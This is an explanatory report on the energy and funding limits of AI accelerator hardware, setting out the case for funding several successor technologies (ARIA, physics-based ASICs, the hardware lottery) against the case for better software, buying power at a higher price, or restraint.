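# Energy and funding limits on AI hardware, and the case for backing several successor technologies

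## What AI chips do, and what they cost in energy and money

AI accelerators are chips designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots, coding agents and image generators. Almost all of them are digital silicon chips, and AI companies install them by the tens of thousands in data centers. Each new generation does more work per unit of energy than the last, but demand for computing has grown faster than efficiency, so electricity use and hardware spending keep rising. Some researchers and funders conclude that silicon is close to its limits and that several possible replacements should be developed at the same time. Others expect companies to find enough electricity and money, think silicon can still improve a lot, or would rather fund a single replacement or restrain demand.

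### What an accelerator computes

A neural network stores what it has learned in its parameters, or weights, which are numbers arranged in large tables called matrices. To process text, the software turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one table after another. Each entry in the result is a sum of products, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ and so on, so the work mostly consists of repeatedly multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. Each multiplication and each addition counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP, named after the format computers use to store decimal numbers. Jacob Austin, Sholto Douglas and colleagues describe a deep learning model as "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications" in *All About Rooflines* (2025), a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, an online textbook from Google DeepMind.

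An ordinary processor can do this arithmetic, but it uses most of its energy on other things, such as handling instructions and moving numbers in and out of small local memories. The addition itself uses very little. In *Architectures for the AI Era*, a talk on Google's accelerators, Jouppi (2025) gives 0.03 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for an 8-bit addition on an older silicon process.

Google's accelerator, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), avoids much of that overhead with a grid of multiply-and-add units. The first version had 256 rows and 256 columns of them, according to *Tools and Methodologies for System-Level Design* (2025), or 65,536 in total. The chip loads a block of weights into the grid and then streams the inputs through. Each unit multiplies each input by its own weight, adds the partial sum from the unit above, and sends the new sum to the unit below, so no intermediate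 result goes back to memory. By Jouppi's account, each fetched number is then used in more than 100 operations, and the energy overhead per operation falls more than tenfold. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the other main type of accelerator, also contain dedicated matrix units.

A stack of fast memory sits next to the grid, and the link between the two is often the bottleneck, as How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* explains. The specifications for NVIDIA's current Rubin GPU, for example, list 4 quadrillion 16-bit FLOP per second and a memory link of 19.2 trillion bytes per second, so the chip has to perform about 200 operations for every byte it reads, or part of the arithmetic hardware sits idle.

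Reading memory also uses a lot of energy. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives illustrative figures of about 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit operation and about 5 picojoules to read a single bit from main memory. At those rates, fetching one 16-bit number takes as much energy as about 500 operations on it. This is why so much of the hardware debate concerns data movement rather than arithmetic.

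### Training and inference

Training sets the model's parameters. The software runs text through the model, measures how wrong the predictions are, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Inference uses the finished model to answer requests.

The arithmetic differs by a factor of three. In inference each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the cost is about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training includes that same forward pass and then a backward pass, which works out how the error depends on each parameter and on each intermediate result, at 2 FLOP apiece. The total comes to about 6, as How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives. (The rule leaves out some extra work that grows with the length of the text.)

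In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an overview from the research group Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) estimates that training a recent frontier model takes around 10²⁶ FLOP. A chatbot's reply takes roughly 10¹⁴, which is what a model with 100 billion active parameters would need for 500 tokens. One training run therefore uses as much computing as about a trillion replies, a total that a billion people sending ten messages a day would reach in a hundred days. AI agents use far more computing per request than a simple chatbot does. Ostrovsky also reports that companies use many times as much computing on experiments, dead ends and models they never release as on the final training run.

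Training and inference also strain different parts of the chip. Training processes thousands of tokens at once, so the chip uses each weight many times after reading it from memory. A chatbot writes its answer one token at a time, and the chips must read all the weights again for each token. With a 200-billion-parameter model spread over 32 older TPUs, that reading alone takes about 10 milliseconds per token. Operators process many users' requests together so that each read serves all of them. On one TPU model, arithmetic rather than memory reads becomes the limit only above roughly 240 tokens per batch. Google has now split its product line accordingly, and *Our eighth generation TPUs* (Vahdat, April 2026) describes one chip with more arithmetic throughput for training and another with more memory bandwidth for inference.

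### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, measured in watts. One watt is one joule per second. The total energy a machine uses over time is measured in joules or watt-hours. A data center's grid connection limits the power it can draw, and its electricity bill depends mostly on the energy it uses.

NVIDIA lists 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt (MW) site, or 2,500 watts per GPU including supporting equipment. At 16-bit precision, the GPUs' combined peak is 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take a little over seven days. Real runs fall short of the peak because chips wait for memory and for each other. Constantin's 2023 essay *The Transistor Cliff* put typical utilization between 30 and 75 percent. At half of peak, the run takes about two weeks. If the site draws its full 100 MW throughout, the run uses about 35 gigawatt-hours,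 as much as roughly 3,300 American households use in a year. A site with half the power could do the same run with the same energy, but it would take a month.

Efficiency is useful work per joule, and it depends on how much of the system is counted. Ostrovsky notes that less than half of the power in an AI data center reaches the chips, and that cooling takes a significant share of the rest. A new device that halves the energy used for arithmetic therefore does not halve the site's energy use, and may save much less if memory and cooling use as much energy as before.

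### The transistor and the cost of a switch

Nearly all digital chips use complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor (CMOS) technology. A CMOS transistor is a switch. A small electrode, the gate, sits on a very thin insulator above a channel of silicon, and the voltage on the gate determines whether current can flow through the channel. CMOS circuits pair two opposite types of transistor. In a steady state, one transistor in each pair is off and almost no current flows, so the circuit uses energy mainly when it switches.

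The gate, together with the wire leading to it, acts as a tiny capacitor, a store of electric charge. Charging a capacitance C to a voltage V stores ½CV² of energy and loses about the same amount as heat in the circuit on the way. When the circuit switches back, the stored half turns into heat as well. One full cycle thus costs about CV². The square matters a great deal, since halving the voltage cuts the energy to a quarter, while halving the capacitance only halves it. Wires count as much as transistors here, and Ho and colleagues think it likely that they now account for most of the energy. (Physics does set a floor under the erasure of a bit, the Landauer limit, but today's switches are far above it.)

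Transistors also leak a small current when they are off. This current depends exponentially on the threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which the transistor turns on.

### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Moore's law is a claim about the number of transistors on a chip, though people often use the name for any improvement in computers. Gordon Moore, then research director at Fairchild Semiconductor, projected in 1965 that the number of components per chip would double every year, and in 1975 he slowed the forecast to every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965* page. An Intel Pentium held nearly 5 million transistors in 1995. A Rubin GPU holds 336 billion, according to the hardware news site Wccftech. That is one doubling every 1.9 years over three decades, although NVIDIA needs two large pieces of silicon per GPU to reach that count.

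Dennard scaling concerns heat. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor κ and lower the voltage by the same factor:

- Capacitance falls by κ, so the switching energy CV² falls by κ³.
- The circuit switches κ times faster, so its power falls by κ².
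- Its area also falls by κ², so the power per unit of area stays the same.

With κ = 1.4, a chip of the same size holds twice as many transistors, runs 1.4 times faster, uses about 2.7 times less energy per switch and gives off no more heat. Dennard and colleagues concluded that even with many more circuits per chip "the cooling problem is essentially unchanged". They built test devices at κ = 5, which largely behaved as predicted. They also found that a transistor's leakage below its threshold voltage does not scale, an exception that later ended the trend.

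A circuit can stay fast at a lower supply voltage only if its transistors' threshold voltage also falls, which increases leakage. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) gives an example in which a threshold difference of about 160 millivolts corresponds to a hundredfold difference in leakage. The paper also describes the resulting slowdown in voltage scaling. Supply voltage had fallen roughly in step with transistor size from the mid-1990s, but from the 130-nanometer generation onward it fell slowly or not at all. Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge put the practical minimum for supply voltage near 1 volt. Jouppi dates the end of Dennard scaling to around 2004.

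If the voltage stays fixed, shrinking transistors by the same factor of 1.4 reduces the switching energy by a factor of only 1.4 instead of 2.7. Twice as many transistors at the same clock speed then produce 1.4 times as much heat per unit of area. At about this time, chipmakers stopped raising clock speeds and turned to many slower units working in parallel, and then to specialized hardware such as accelerators. Moore's law continued after Dennard scaling ended, so chips can keep gaining transistors but get hotter as they do.

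### Two budgets

Spending on AI computing divides into capital expenditure and running costs. Capital expenditure buys things that last for years, such as chips, buildings, cooling plant, transformers and sometimes a company's own gas turbines. Running costs recur, and electricity is the most important here. Google's engineers judge a chip by its total cost of ownership, which is the sum of both and, in Jouppi's definition, includes the power the chip uses over its lifetime.

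A 100 MW site running at full power all year uses 876 gigawatt-hours. That costs about $130 million at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is near the low end of the range Ostrovsky shows for US prices since 2000. Ostrovsky calls energy costs small relative to hardware costs, and infers that companies willing to pay for the chips will probably manage to pay for the power.

But a company that cannot get a grid connection cannot run its chips, whatever the price of electricity. Vahdat writes that in today's data centers power, "not just chip supply, is a binding constraint". Whether a more efficient technology is worth having therefore depends on whether money or power is the tighter limit. Suppose a new chip needs half the energy per operation but costs twice as much per operation to buy. It is a bad deal for a company short of money, because electricity is the smaller of the two expenses. A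 company with plenty of money and a fixed 100 MW connection could use it to double its computing.

### Three kinds of hardware change

Proposals for doing better differ in how much of the existing machine they keep.

**Better CMOS chips** keep the silicon transistor and digital logic. Engineers can shrink or stack the transistors, shorten the wires, move memory closer to the logic, or use lower-precision numbers. Lower precision has recently made chips much faster. A Rubin GPU performs 4 quadrillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 35 quadrillion in its 4-bit training format. Existing software mostly works on these chips.

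**New devices for digital logic** replace the transistor with a switch that uses other materials or other physics but still computes in ones and zeros. The usual hope is a lower voltage or less leakage, which would restore a way of improving chips that stopped working around 2004. Existing programs could in principle still run, but the factories would have to change. Constantin mentions that a team at Tsinghua University reported a 0.34-nanometer transistor made of graphene and molybdenum disulfide, but adds that making one in a laboratory is a long way from putting hundreds of billions on a chip.

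**Machines that compute in another way** do not use the standard digital scheme. Some store each weight as the conductance of a memory cell and use the currents through the cells to multiply. Others use light, or communicate through brief spikes as neurons do. Reversible circuits recover energy that ordinary CMOS turns into heat. The algorithms and programming tools for these machines may have to change along with the hardware.

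These categories overlap. Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, propose brain-inspired chips that stack new memory devices on top of ordinary silicon processors, a design that draws on all three. Still, the distinction helps in estimating time and cost, since a design that needs a new factory process and new software has more ways to fail than one that needs neither.

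### The question in dispute

Katti and colleagues write that "global energy production cannot keep up" with the demand for computing, and that further progress will require fundamentally new devices and materials. Ostrovsky, asked in effect whether US energy production can keep up, answers "Probably", reasoning that supply will grow if demand does. What to fund depends on which limit is reached first, and when, so neither position settles the question. If grid connections run short within a few years, only hardware that is nearly ready can help. If investors lose patience before power runs short, an efficient but expensive chip will not help. If silicon reaches its limits first, sometime in the 2030s, there may be time to develop several replacements and see which work.

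## The case for funding several successors to current hardware

Few people who want to back several new hardware technologies at once set out their whole argument in one place. Put together from the writings of research funders, physicists, chip startups and national-security analysts, it runs as follows:

1. Demand for AI computing grows faster than hardware efficiency. (Empirical.)
2. Electricity supply and capital cannot grow fast enough to cover the difference for long. (Empirical where it concerns how quickly utilities can build, economic where it concerns how much investors will pay.)
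3. Digital CMOS cannot improve enough to close the gap. (Empirical.)
4. Physics allows far more efficient machines. (Empirical.)
5. Nobody can yet tell which of the candidates will work. (Empirical, though it concerns what experts know rather than how chips behave.)
6. One success is worth far more than the failures cost. (Economic.)

So governments and investors should fund several candidates now.

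The conclusion leans on all six. If silicon could close the gap, the money should go to better silicon. If experts could already pick the winner, the high value of a success would be a reason to fund that one project generously and skip the rest. The "now" comes from lead times. SCSP's *National Action Plan for U.S. Leadership in Advanced Compute & Microelectronics* (2023) gives 10 to 20 years as the average time from a breakthrough in chips to a commercial product, so hardware for the late 2030s would have to be in laboratories already. (SCSP, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is an American think tank that works on technology and national security.)

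### Who holds which premises

The claims about demand, power and money have the widest support. SCSP warned in 2023 that, on current trends, computing could need more energy by 2040 than the world generates. Dongarra, Reed and Gannon note in *Ride the Wave, Build the Future* that a company can build a data center in months, but power plants and transmission lines usually take much longer, so planners often have to settle a site's power supply years before anyone designs the computers that will use it. SCSP also cites projections that a single 2-nanometer chip would cost $725 million to design and a factory for such chips more than $30 billion to build.

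The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) reports that the cost and energy advantages of shrinking transistors "have nearly stopped". Engineer Kaushik Roy attributes silicon's limits to the separation of processor and memory, which forces chips to move data back and forth (Purdue University, 2026). Naveen Rao, who runs the startup Unconventional AI, argues that incremental improvements will not be enough (The Next Web, June 2026). Dongarra and colleagues are less committed to successor technologies. They want a national project to cut the energy per scientific result to about a hundredth, but they expect much of the saving to come from better algorithms, memory and connections between chips, with brain-inspired and quantum machines used for particular jobs.

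Rao's investors also argue that physics allows computers to be far more efficient. The usual benchmark is the Landauer limit, about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit at room temperature. Lightspeed, a venture capital firm, says today's computers are 10 billion times less efficient than that. Another venture capital firm, a16z, writes that chips designed for probabilistic work could in theory run on about a thousandth of the power. Both firms gain if Unconventional AI succeeds, and neither needs premise 5 to justify backing the company.

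The evidence for premise 5 comes partly from interviews with seven specialists in possible replacements for the silicon transistor, reported in Morgan (2023), *Demonstration of Expert Elicitation as a Tool in Critical Technology Assessment*. The specialists broadly agreed that no drop-in replacement was likely within ten years. They also described the tunnel transistor, a switch that relies on electrons passing through a barrier by a quantum effect. It had become a leading candidate because simulations showed it switching faster with less energy, but real materials varied too much and the measured gains were small.

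For each of three other new transistor types, the specialists estimate that an early demonstration would cost around $100 million and proof of commercial viability around $1 billion. Premise 6 compares costs of this size with the benefit to the whole economy. *Semiconductors after Moore's Law* (Thompson, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2023) often puts that benefit above a trillion dollars for a single success.

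### ARIA's thesis

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the British government, has acted on most of this argument. Its programme director for computing, Suraj Bramhavar, wrote the founding document, *Nature computes better* (Bramhavar, 2023). Bramhavar puts the energy needed to flip a bit in digital hardware at about 1,000 times the fundamental limit, and says it has stopped falling. Sending that bit across a chip takes 10,000 times more energy than flipping it.

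If the limit meant is Landauer's, flipping a bit takes about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules and moving it across the chip takes about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, or 0.03 picojoules. That matches Jouppi's figure for an 8-bit addition, so moving one bit would take as much energy as the whole addition. A perfect switch would therefore save almost nothing by itself. For this reason, Bramhavar wants new technologies either to use less energy for both moving data and arithmetic, or to do so much computation each time they move data that the energy used to move it becomes negligible.

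Living things provide the evidence that much better hardware is possible. In *Unlocking AI compute hardware at 1/1000th the cost* (2023), the plan for the funding programme that followed, Bramhavar calls nature an "existence proof" and lists three ways natural systems differ from computers. They typically do not separate memory from computation, they use noise and values between 0 and 1, and they do not advance in fixed time steps.

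Bramhavar considers AI a good first target for machines like these because neural networks tolerate imprecision and rely on very few kinds of operation. Even a chip that only multiplied matrices would be valuable if it did so cheaply. Resistors can do that multiplication directly. The current through a resistor is the voltage V times the conductance G (Ohm's law), and where wires meet, their currents add (Kirchhoff's law). A column of resistors therefore delivers G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + G₃V₃ + …, the same weighted sum that an accelerator computes with thousands of transistors. Published proposals project gains of more than a thousandfold for this operation, at limited precision.

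Bramhavar accepts that new hardware is riskier than new algorithms, but expects much larger gains from it. ARIA therefore spread its money across several approaches, inviting ideas that included denser memory, optical matrix multipliers, brain-inspired designs, probabilistic hardware and repurposed quantum devices. According to ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2026), the programme launched in 2024 and initially funded 12 projects in a field that existing funding and commercial models struggled to support. Bramhavar also listed questions ARIA had not resolved in 2023, including whether its cost estimates held at industrial scale and whether its targets would still be a big step after three to five more years of progress by the chip industry.

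### Physics-based chips

Aifer, Belateche and colleagues (2025) make a more detailed case for premise 4 in *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs*. An ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) is a chip designed for one kind of task. Seven of the 14 authors work for Normal Computing, a New York company that develops such chips. An eighth is Bramhavar, whose programme funds the company, according to Pulse 2.0's *Normal Computing Picked For ARIA's £50 Million Scaling Compute Program*.

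Their argument is that digital chips waste energy pretending to be something they are not. Transistors and wires are physical objects that hold on to charge, push back on each other and jitter with heat. Conventional design suppresses all of this to maintain four idealizations:

- *Statelessness.* A logic gate's output should depend only on its present inputs and not on earlier ones. Real components keep a trace of what came before, so the circuit has to run slowly enough for each step to settle. Storage sits in separate components, and data has to travel to and from them.
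- *Unidirectionality.* Signals should run from input to output, and the output should never disturb the input. Physical influence normally runs both ways, as between two pendulums hanging from one beam. Blocking the return path costs energy, and a designer who wants feedback has to wire it in separately.
- *Determinism.* The same inputs should always give the same output. To keep thermal noise from flipping bits, designers hold the supply voltage well above it, which makes every switch cost more energy.
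- *Synchronization.* A central clock tells every part of the chip when to take the next step. The clock signal has to reach the whole chip, and fast circuits wait for slow ones.

Bringing a chip closer to these ideals takes more energy, adds delay or makes the chip more complex. Some of that energy can work against the program the chip runs. Many image generators, for example, start from random noise and refine it step by step, so a chip that has used energy to suppress physical noise uses more to produce artificial noise.

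Aifer and colleagues propose dropping some or all of the four wherever the task allows. A designer might lower the voltage and accept occasional errors, or let neighboring components influence each other and read the state they settle into. Multiplying two numbers takes tens to hundreds of transistors in a conventional chip but only a handful of components in a physics-based one. To suggest how much of a chip's physics goes unused, they note that a digital NOT gate performs one operation per clock cycle, while simulating its internal currents and voltages over that cycle can take millions of FLOP. A system that takes a lot of computation to simulate may still not compute anything useful, and they regard finding a use for the physics as the core challenge.

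They also note that Amdahl's law limits the benefit. If a fraction x of a program's running time can move to the new chip, the whole program speeds up by at most 1/(1 − x). With 90 percent moved, the program can run at most ten times faster, however fast the new chip is. A similar limit applies to energy. They suggest redesigning the algorithms so that more of the work suits the chip.

Aifer and colleagues want several technologies because they expect future computers to combine many specialized chips, each suited to a different job. In that case, several technologies would be worth having even if experts knew that all of them would work.

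### The hardware lottery

AI companies would benefit from a chip that uses a thousandth of the energy, so anyone arguing for public funding has to explain why they would overlook one. One explanation is what Hooker (2020) calls winning the hardware lottery, when a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks are Hooker's main example. Researchers had backpropagation, the method for working out how to adjust each parameter, in the 1960s, and reinvented it twice. By 1989 they had combined it with the layered networks that later proved good at recognizing images. Most of the field still ignored these methods for another two decades, largely because the ordinary processors of the time handled instructions one after another and ran out of memory bandwidth on large matrices. A few groups built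 special machines, but Thinking Machines, which made one of them, went bankrupt after its American military research funding ran out. The GPU, a video game chip that happened to be good at doing many simple operations at once, revived neural networks. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

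Hooker thinks the lottery is still running and now favors neural networks. New hardware pays off only if it stays in use for more than about three years, so chip designers optimize for algorithms that are already commercially successful. Researchers then prefer algorithms that run well on those chips. Capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs, which suit matrix multiplication. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips tuned for Transformers, the design behind nearly all chatbots, could lock that design in and leave other ways of generating text without efficient hardware.

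The hardware lottery means that tests on today's software may underestimate new machines, because that software was developed on GPUs. Aifer and colleagues make this point about Transformers. Hooker admits that the evidence for the lottery is thin, since nobody can rerun the history of computing with different chips.

Hooker calls for sustained private and public funding for hardware with no immediate commercial use, which Hooker considers the bottleneck because investors will pay for neural-network chips anyway. Hooker's examples include analog, optical, brain-inspired, quantum and biological machines, as well as transistors made of new materials. SCSP sees a similar problem in venture capital, where conventional funds prefer a ten-year horizon that is too short for much of this work. It proposed a $500 million public fund with a 20-year horizon, large enough to support more attempts.

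### Competition between countries

SCSP's main concern is that the United States might lose its lead to China, where it says the chip industry has received over $200 billion of government support in two decades. Thompson and colleagues add that China now publishes more than the United States on beyond-CMOS devices. This competition changes the calculation in premise 6, because the value of a success depends on which country has it first as well as on how much cheaper computing becomes. The loss from a failed project also looks small compared with the loss if a rival makes the breakthrough first.

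SCSP therefore called for several "moonshots" at once. One would cut the energy use of computing a thousandfold within ten years and aim for a millionfold by 2040. Others would develop quantum computers, superconducting electronics, and systems that let different kinds of machine work together. SCSP argued that the country best able to combine several new forms of computing would take the lead.

Governments have since taken up parts of this. In July 2026 Extropic (2026), which develops "thermodynamic" chips, announced a $75 million letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce to scale up the technology and bring it onshore. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) combines over £1.1 billion of public and private investment, including £750 million for a supercomputer that will mix different kinds of chip. The government's stated reasons are energy, economic growth and less dependence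 on technology that others control. It also considers market forces alone unlikely to turn British research into large companies. In 2023 Bramhavar had suggested another benefit for Britain, that new kinds of hardware might reduce the need for the most advanced chip factories, which the country lacks.

### Access to computing

Training the largest models cost over £100 million by late 2024, and ARIA (2024) argued that this affects who can build AI and what kind of AI they build. Aifer and colleagues also warn that capabilities will concentrate in a few large corporations and governments unless computing changes. If hardware became a thousand times cheaper, a £100 million training run would cost £100,000, which a university department could afford. The argument holds only if a model of that size would still be worth having after the richest companies had spent the money they saved on training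 much larger ones.

Dongarra and colleagues make the case on behalf of scientists, who often cannot buy the best accelerators at any price because the companies that design them keep the newest ones for their own teams and a few partners. They propose putting many small, efficient machines at research institutions around the country instead of building one enormous installation, and compare the change to the arrival of the personal computer.

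## The cases for keeping current hardware, or for using less of it

The argument for backing several successors depends on all of its premises, and critics dispute different ones. Some think AI companies can overcome the electricity shortage by spending more. Others expect better software and more specialized digital chips to provide most of what people want from new hardware. A smaller group agrees that the growth can't last, but would respond by using less computing.

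### Power at a price

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI disagreed in a December 2025 newsletter, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* Its subtitle, as listed on Epoch AI's *AI energy use* page, describes power as "less of a bottleneck than you think".

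Electricity costs little next to the chips it runs, as Ostrovsky notes in an overview for the same group. Figures from a 2024 online debate, *Actually, power plants may be an AI training bottleneck*, suggest how much extra a company could afford to pay for electricity. The H100, NVIDIA's leading chip at the time, cost $30,000 to $40,000 and drew about 2 kilowatts including supporting equipment. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that power costs about $1,800 a year. If a $40,000 chip loses a fifth of its purchase price each year, a company that stores it while waiting for a grid connection loses $8,000 a year, whereas paying double for electricity would add only $1,800. On these numbers, the company should pay up to about five times the normal electricity price rather than wait, even before counting what the chip would earn.

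The extra money can buy gas turbines, which xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used to bring a 140 MW data center online in 122 days, according to Ostrovsky. It can also buy solar panels, though today's batteries run down after a few hours.

Flexible grid connections may offer the most. Utilities build for a few hours of peak demand a year, so much of the system has spare capacity the rest of the time. Ostrovsky gives an estimate that the American grid could supply another 76 GW if data centers partly shut down at the peaks, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25 percent, the equivalent of about 22 hours of complete shutdown. The Council on Foreign Relations' *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* reports a Duke University study with a similar conclusion. Ostrovsky adds, however, that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing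 down the AI buildout*, also thinks the country has enough electricity but has trouble getting it to the right places.

High prices should also attract new suppliers, and there is some evidence that they have. Only a few companies make large gas turbines, but getting around the shortage "proved far easier than many had feared", according to *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), a report from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis. Companies such as Bloom Energy and Wärtsilä found a large market for other kinds of on-site generator. SemiAnalysis expects on-site power to supply well over half of new US data centers from 2028.

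The case for keeping current hardware is strongest while AI buys a fairly small share of electricity. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) starts from a projection that American AI data centers will grow from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030. At the same pace they would need 500 GW by 2035, more electricity than all American customers buy now. AI companies can't get that much by outbidding other customers, so somebody would have to build new generating capacity. The case for current hardware also assumes that investors will keep paying for the chips, because a company that can't finance its hardware has no use for expensive power.

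If data centers can get all the power they are willing to pay for, energy efficiency alone is worth little. A chip that matched the H100 but used no electricity would save its owner $9,000 over five years, so a buyer would pay perhaps a quarter more for it. To offer a larger advantage, a successor would have to be cheaper to make or reach the market while grid connections are still scarce.

### Better software on ordinary chips

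*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives reason to doubt that better AI requires much more arithmetic, as advocates of successor hardware often assume. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. A 100 MW site can complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks, and companies now build sites many times larger.

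Measuring algorithmic progress is awkward, because models soon reach the top of any given test and researchers move on to harder ones. Anson Ho and colleagues dealt with this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) by putting models and tests on one scale. The method, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, is item response theory, which statisticians also use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model gets a capability C, and each test gets a difficulty D and a steepness a. The expected score is

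1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 percent. A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known results. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, provided a chain of other models and tests connects them.

Using a single capability scale, Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. The energy efficiency of AI chips improves by only about 40 percent a year, according to Epoch AI. At sixfold a year, software alone would deliver the thousandfold improvement that ARIA is targeting for new hardware in a little under four years. The software gains would need no new factories, and companies could use them on the chips they already own.

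Small experiments give a lower figure. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also disputes the claims of rapid exponential gains, noting that the recent program nanochat matches GPT-2, a 2019 model, at a 600th of the training cost. That is about 2.5-fold a year over roughly seven years, and part of the gain comes from cheaper chips.

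Two things might explain the gap. First, Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-millionth of a frontier run, and some improvements make a large difference only at scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers: one design saves about 10 percent in a small run but makes a large one four times as efficient. Second, Patel and Han tested only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. They may therefore have missed gains from the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models practice tasks and get rewarded for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well after pretraining, yet their capability scores were 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. This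 progress let o3 do things GPT-4o couldn't, so "a saving of compute" doesn't describe it very well.

If the best algorithmic improvements only work at scale, nobody can find or test them without large runs, which also makes software a poor substitute for hardware. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, researchers at the University of Chicago reviewed past advances, ran small tests of their own, and reported that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A modest final training run can therefore depend on an enormous number of experiments, and a company that stopped buying chips would probably improve its algorithms more slowly too.

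Even so, current hardware shows no sign yet of holding back progress. OpenAI recently published a measure of how well its models predict unseen computer code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the models' error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. The curve doesn't show how much of this speedup came from better algorithms and how much from larger training runs, but the models were all trained on digital silicon.

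### When efficiency raises total use

Software, cooling and specialized digital chips can all save energy at once. Columbia Business School estimates that together they could help operators cut energy use by a factor of 10 to 40, but thinks this is unlikely to fully offset the growth in demand. The savings might even increase demand, because people use more of something when it gets cheaper. Economists call the part of the saving lost this way the rebound effect.

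Suppose efficiency improves by a factor η (so η = 2 means twice the work per joule), and the price of computing falls by the same factor. If use grows as η^ε, where ε measures how strongly people respond to price, then total energy use changes by a factor of η^(ε − 1). Doubling efficiency cuts energy use by 29 percent if ε = 0.5, but raises it by 41 percent if ε = 1.5. Better efficiency therefore reduces total energy use only if ε is below 1, and nobody has a good estimate of ε for AI.

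The formula fits software better than chips. A better algorithm reduces the need for both chips and electricity, so the price of computing falls. A chip that saves only electricity barely changes that price, because electricity is a small part of it, so the rebound should be weak. But at a site with a fixed grid connection, the owner will probably use the freed power to run more chips, and the site's energy use then doesn't fall.

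Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker (2025), in *Limits to AI Growth*, quote a projection that shows how far growth could outrun efficiency. It compares a training run in 2030 with that of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model from Meta that drew about 27 MW:

- Better hardware gives a factor of 4, and lower-precision numbers another 2.
- Training for three times as long spreads the work out, which makes 24 in all.
- The run is 5,000 times larger, so it still draws about 200 times as much power, or more than 5 GW.

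Longer training lowers the power but not the energy, so the energy per run would rise about 600-fold.

Anthropic, too, has spent more on computing as its software has improved. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts its computing spending at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, with growth of about fourfold a year. Anthropic's chief scientist credits algorithms for most of the recent progress, yet the company has been buying computing as fast as almost anyone. Greater efficiency may not have caused this growth, since better models and competition also raise demand, but it plainly hasn't led Anthropic to buy less hardware.

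Demand for electricity doesn't always grow faster than efficiency, though. In 1999 the American coal industry claimed that information technology would need half the country's electricity by 2020. Lovins (2025), an energy analyst, recalls that many people believed this and that it turned out to be very wrong. Lovins thinks AI's technical efficiency roughly quadruples each year, and warns that investors could waste hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers and power plants that nobody will need.

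The rebound effect is also a problem for some supporters of successor hardware. It does no harm if the goal is more computing, because the extra use is the benefit. But if a government wants to reduce electricity demand and funds a chip that is a thousand times more efficient, people may do a thousand times more computing and use as much electricity as before.

### The case for restraint

Bhardwaj and colleagues at the University of Toronto conclude from this that efficiency won't be enough and that AI companies should aim for less growth. Otherwise, they argue, AI could follow a pattern called overshoot and collapse.

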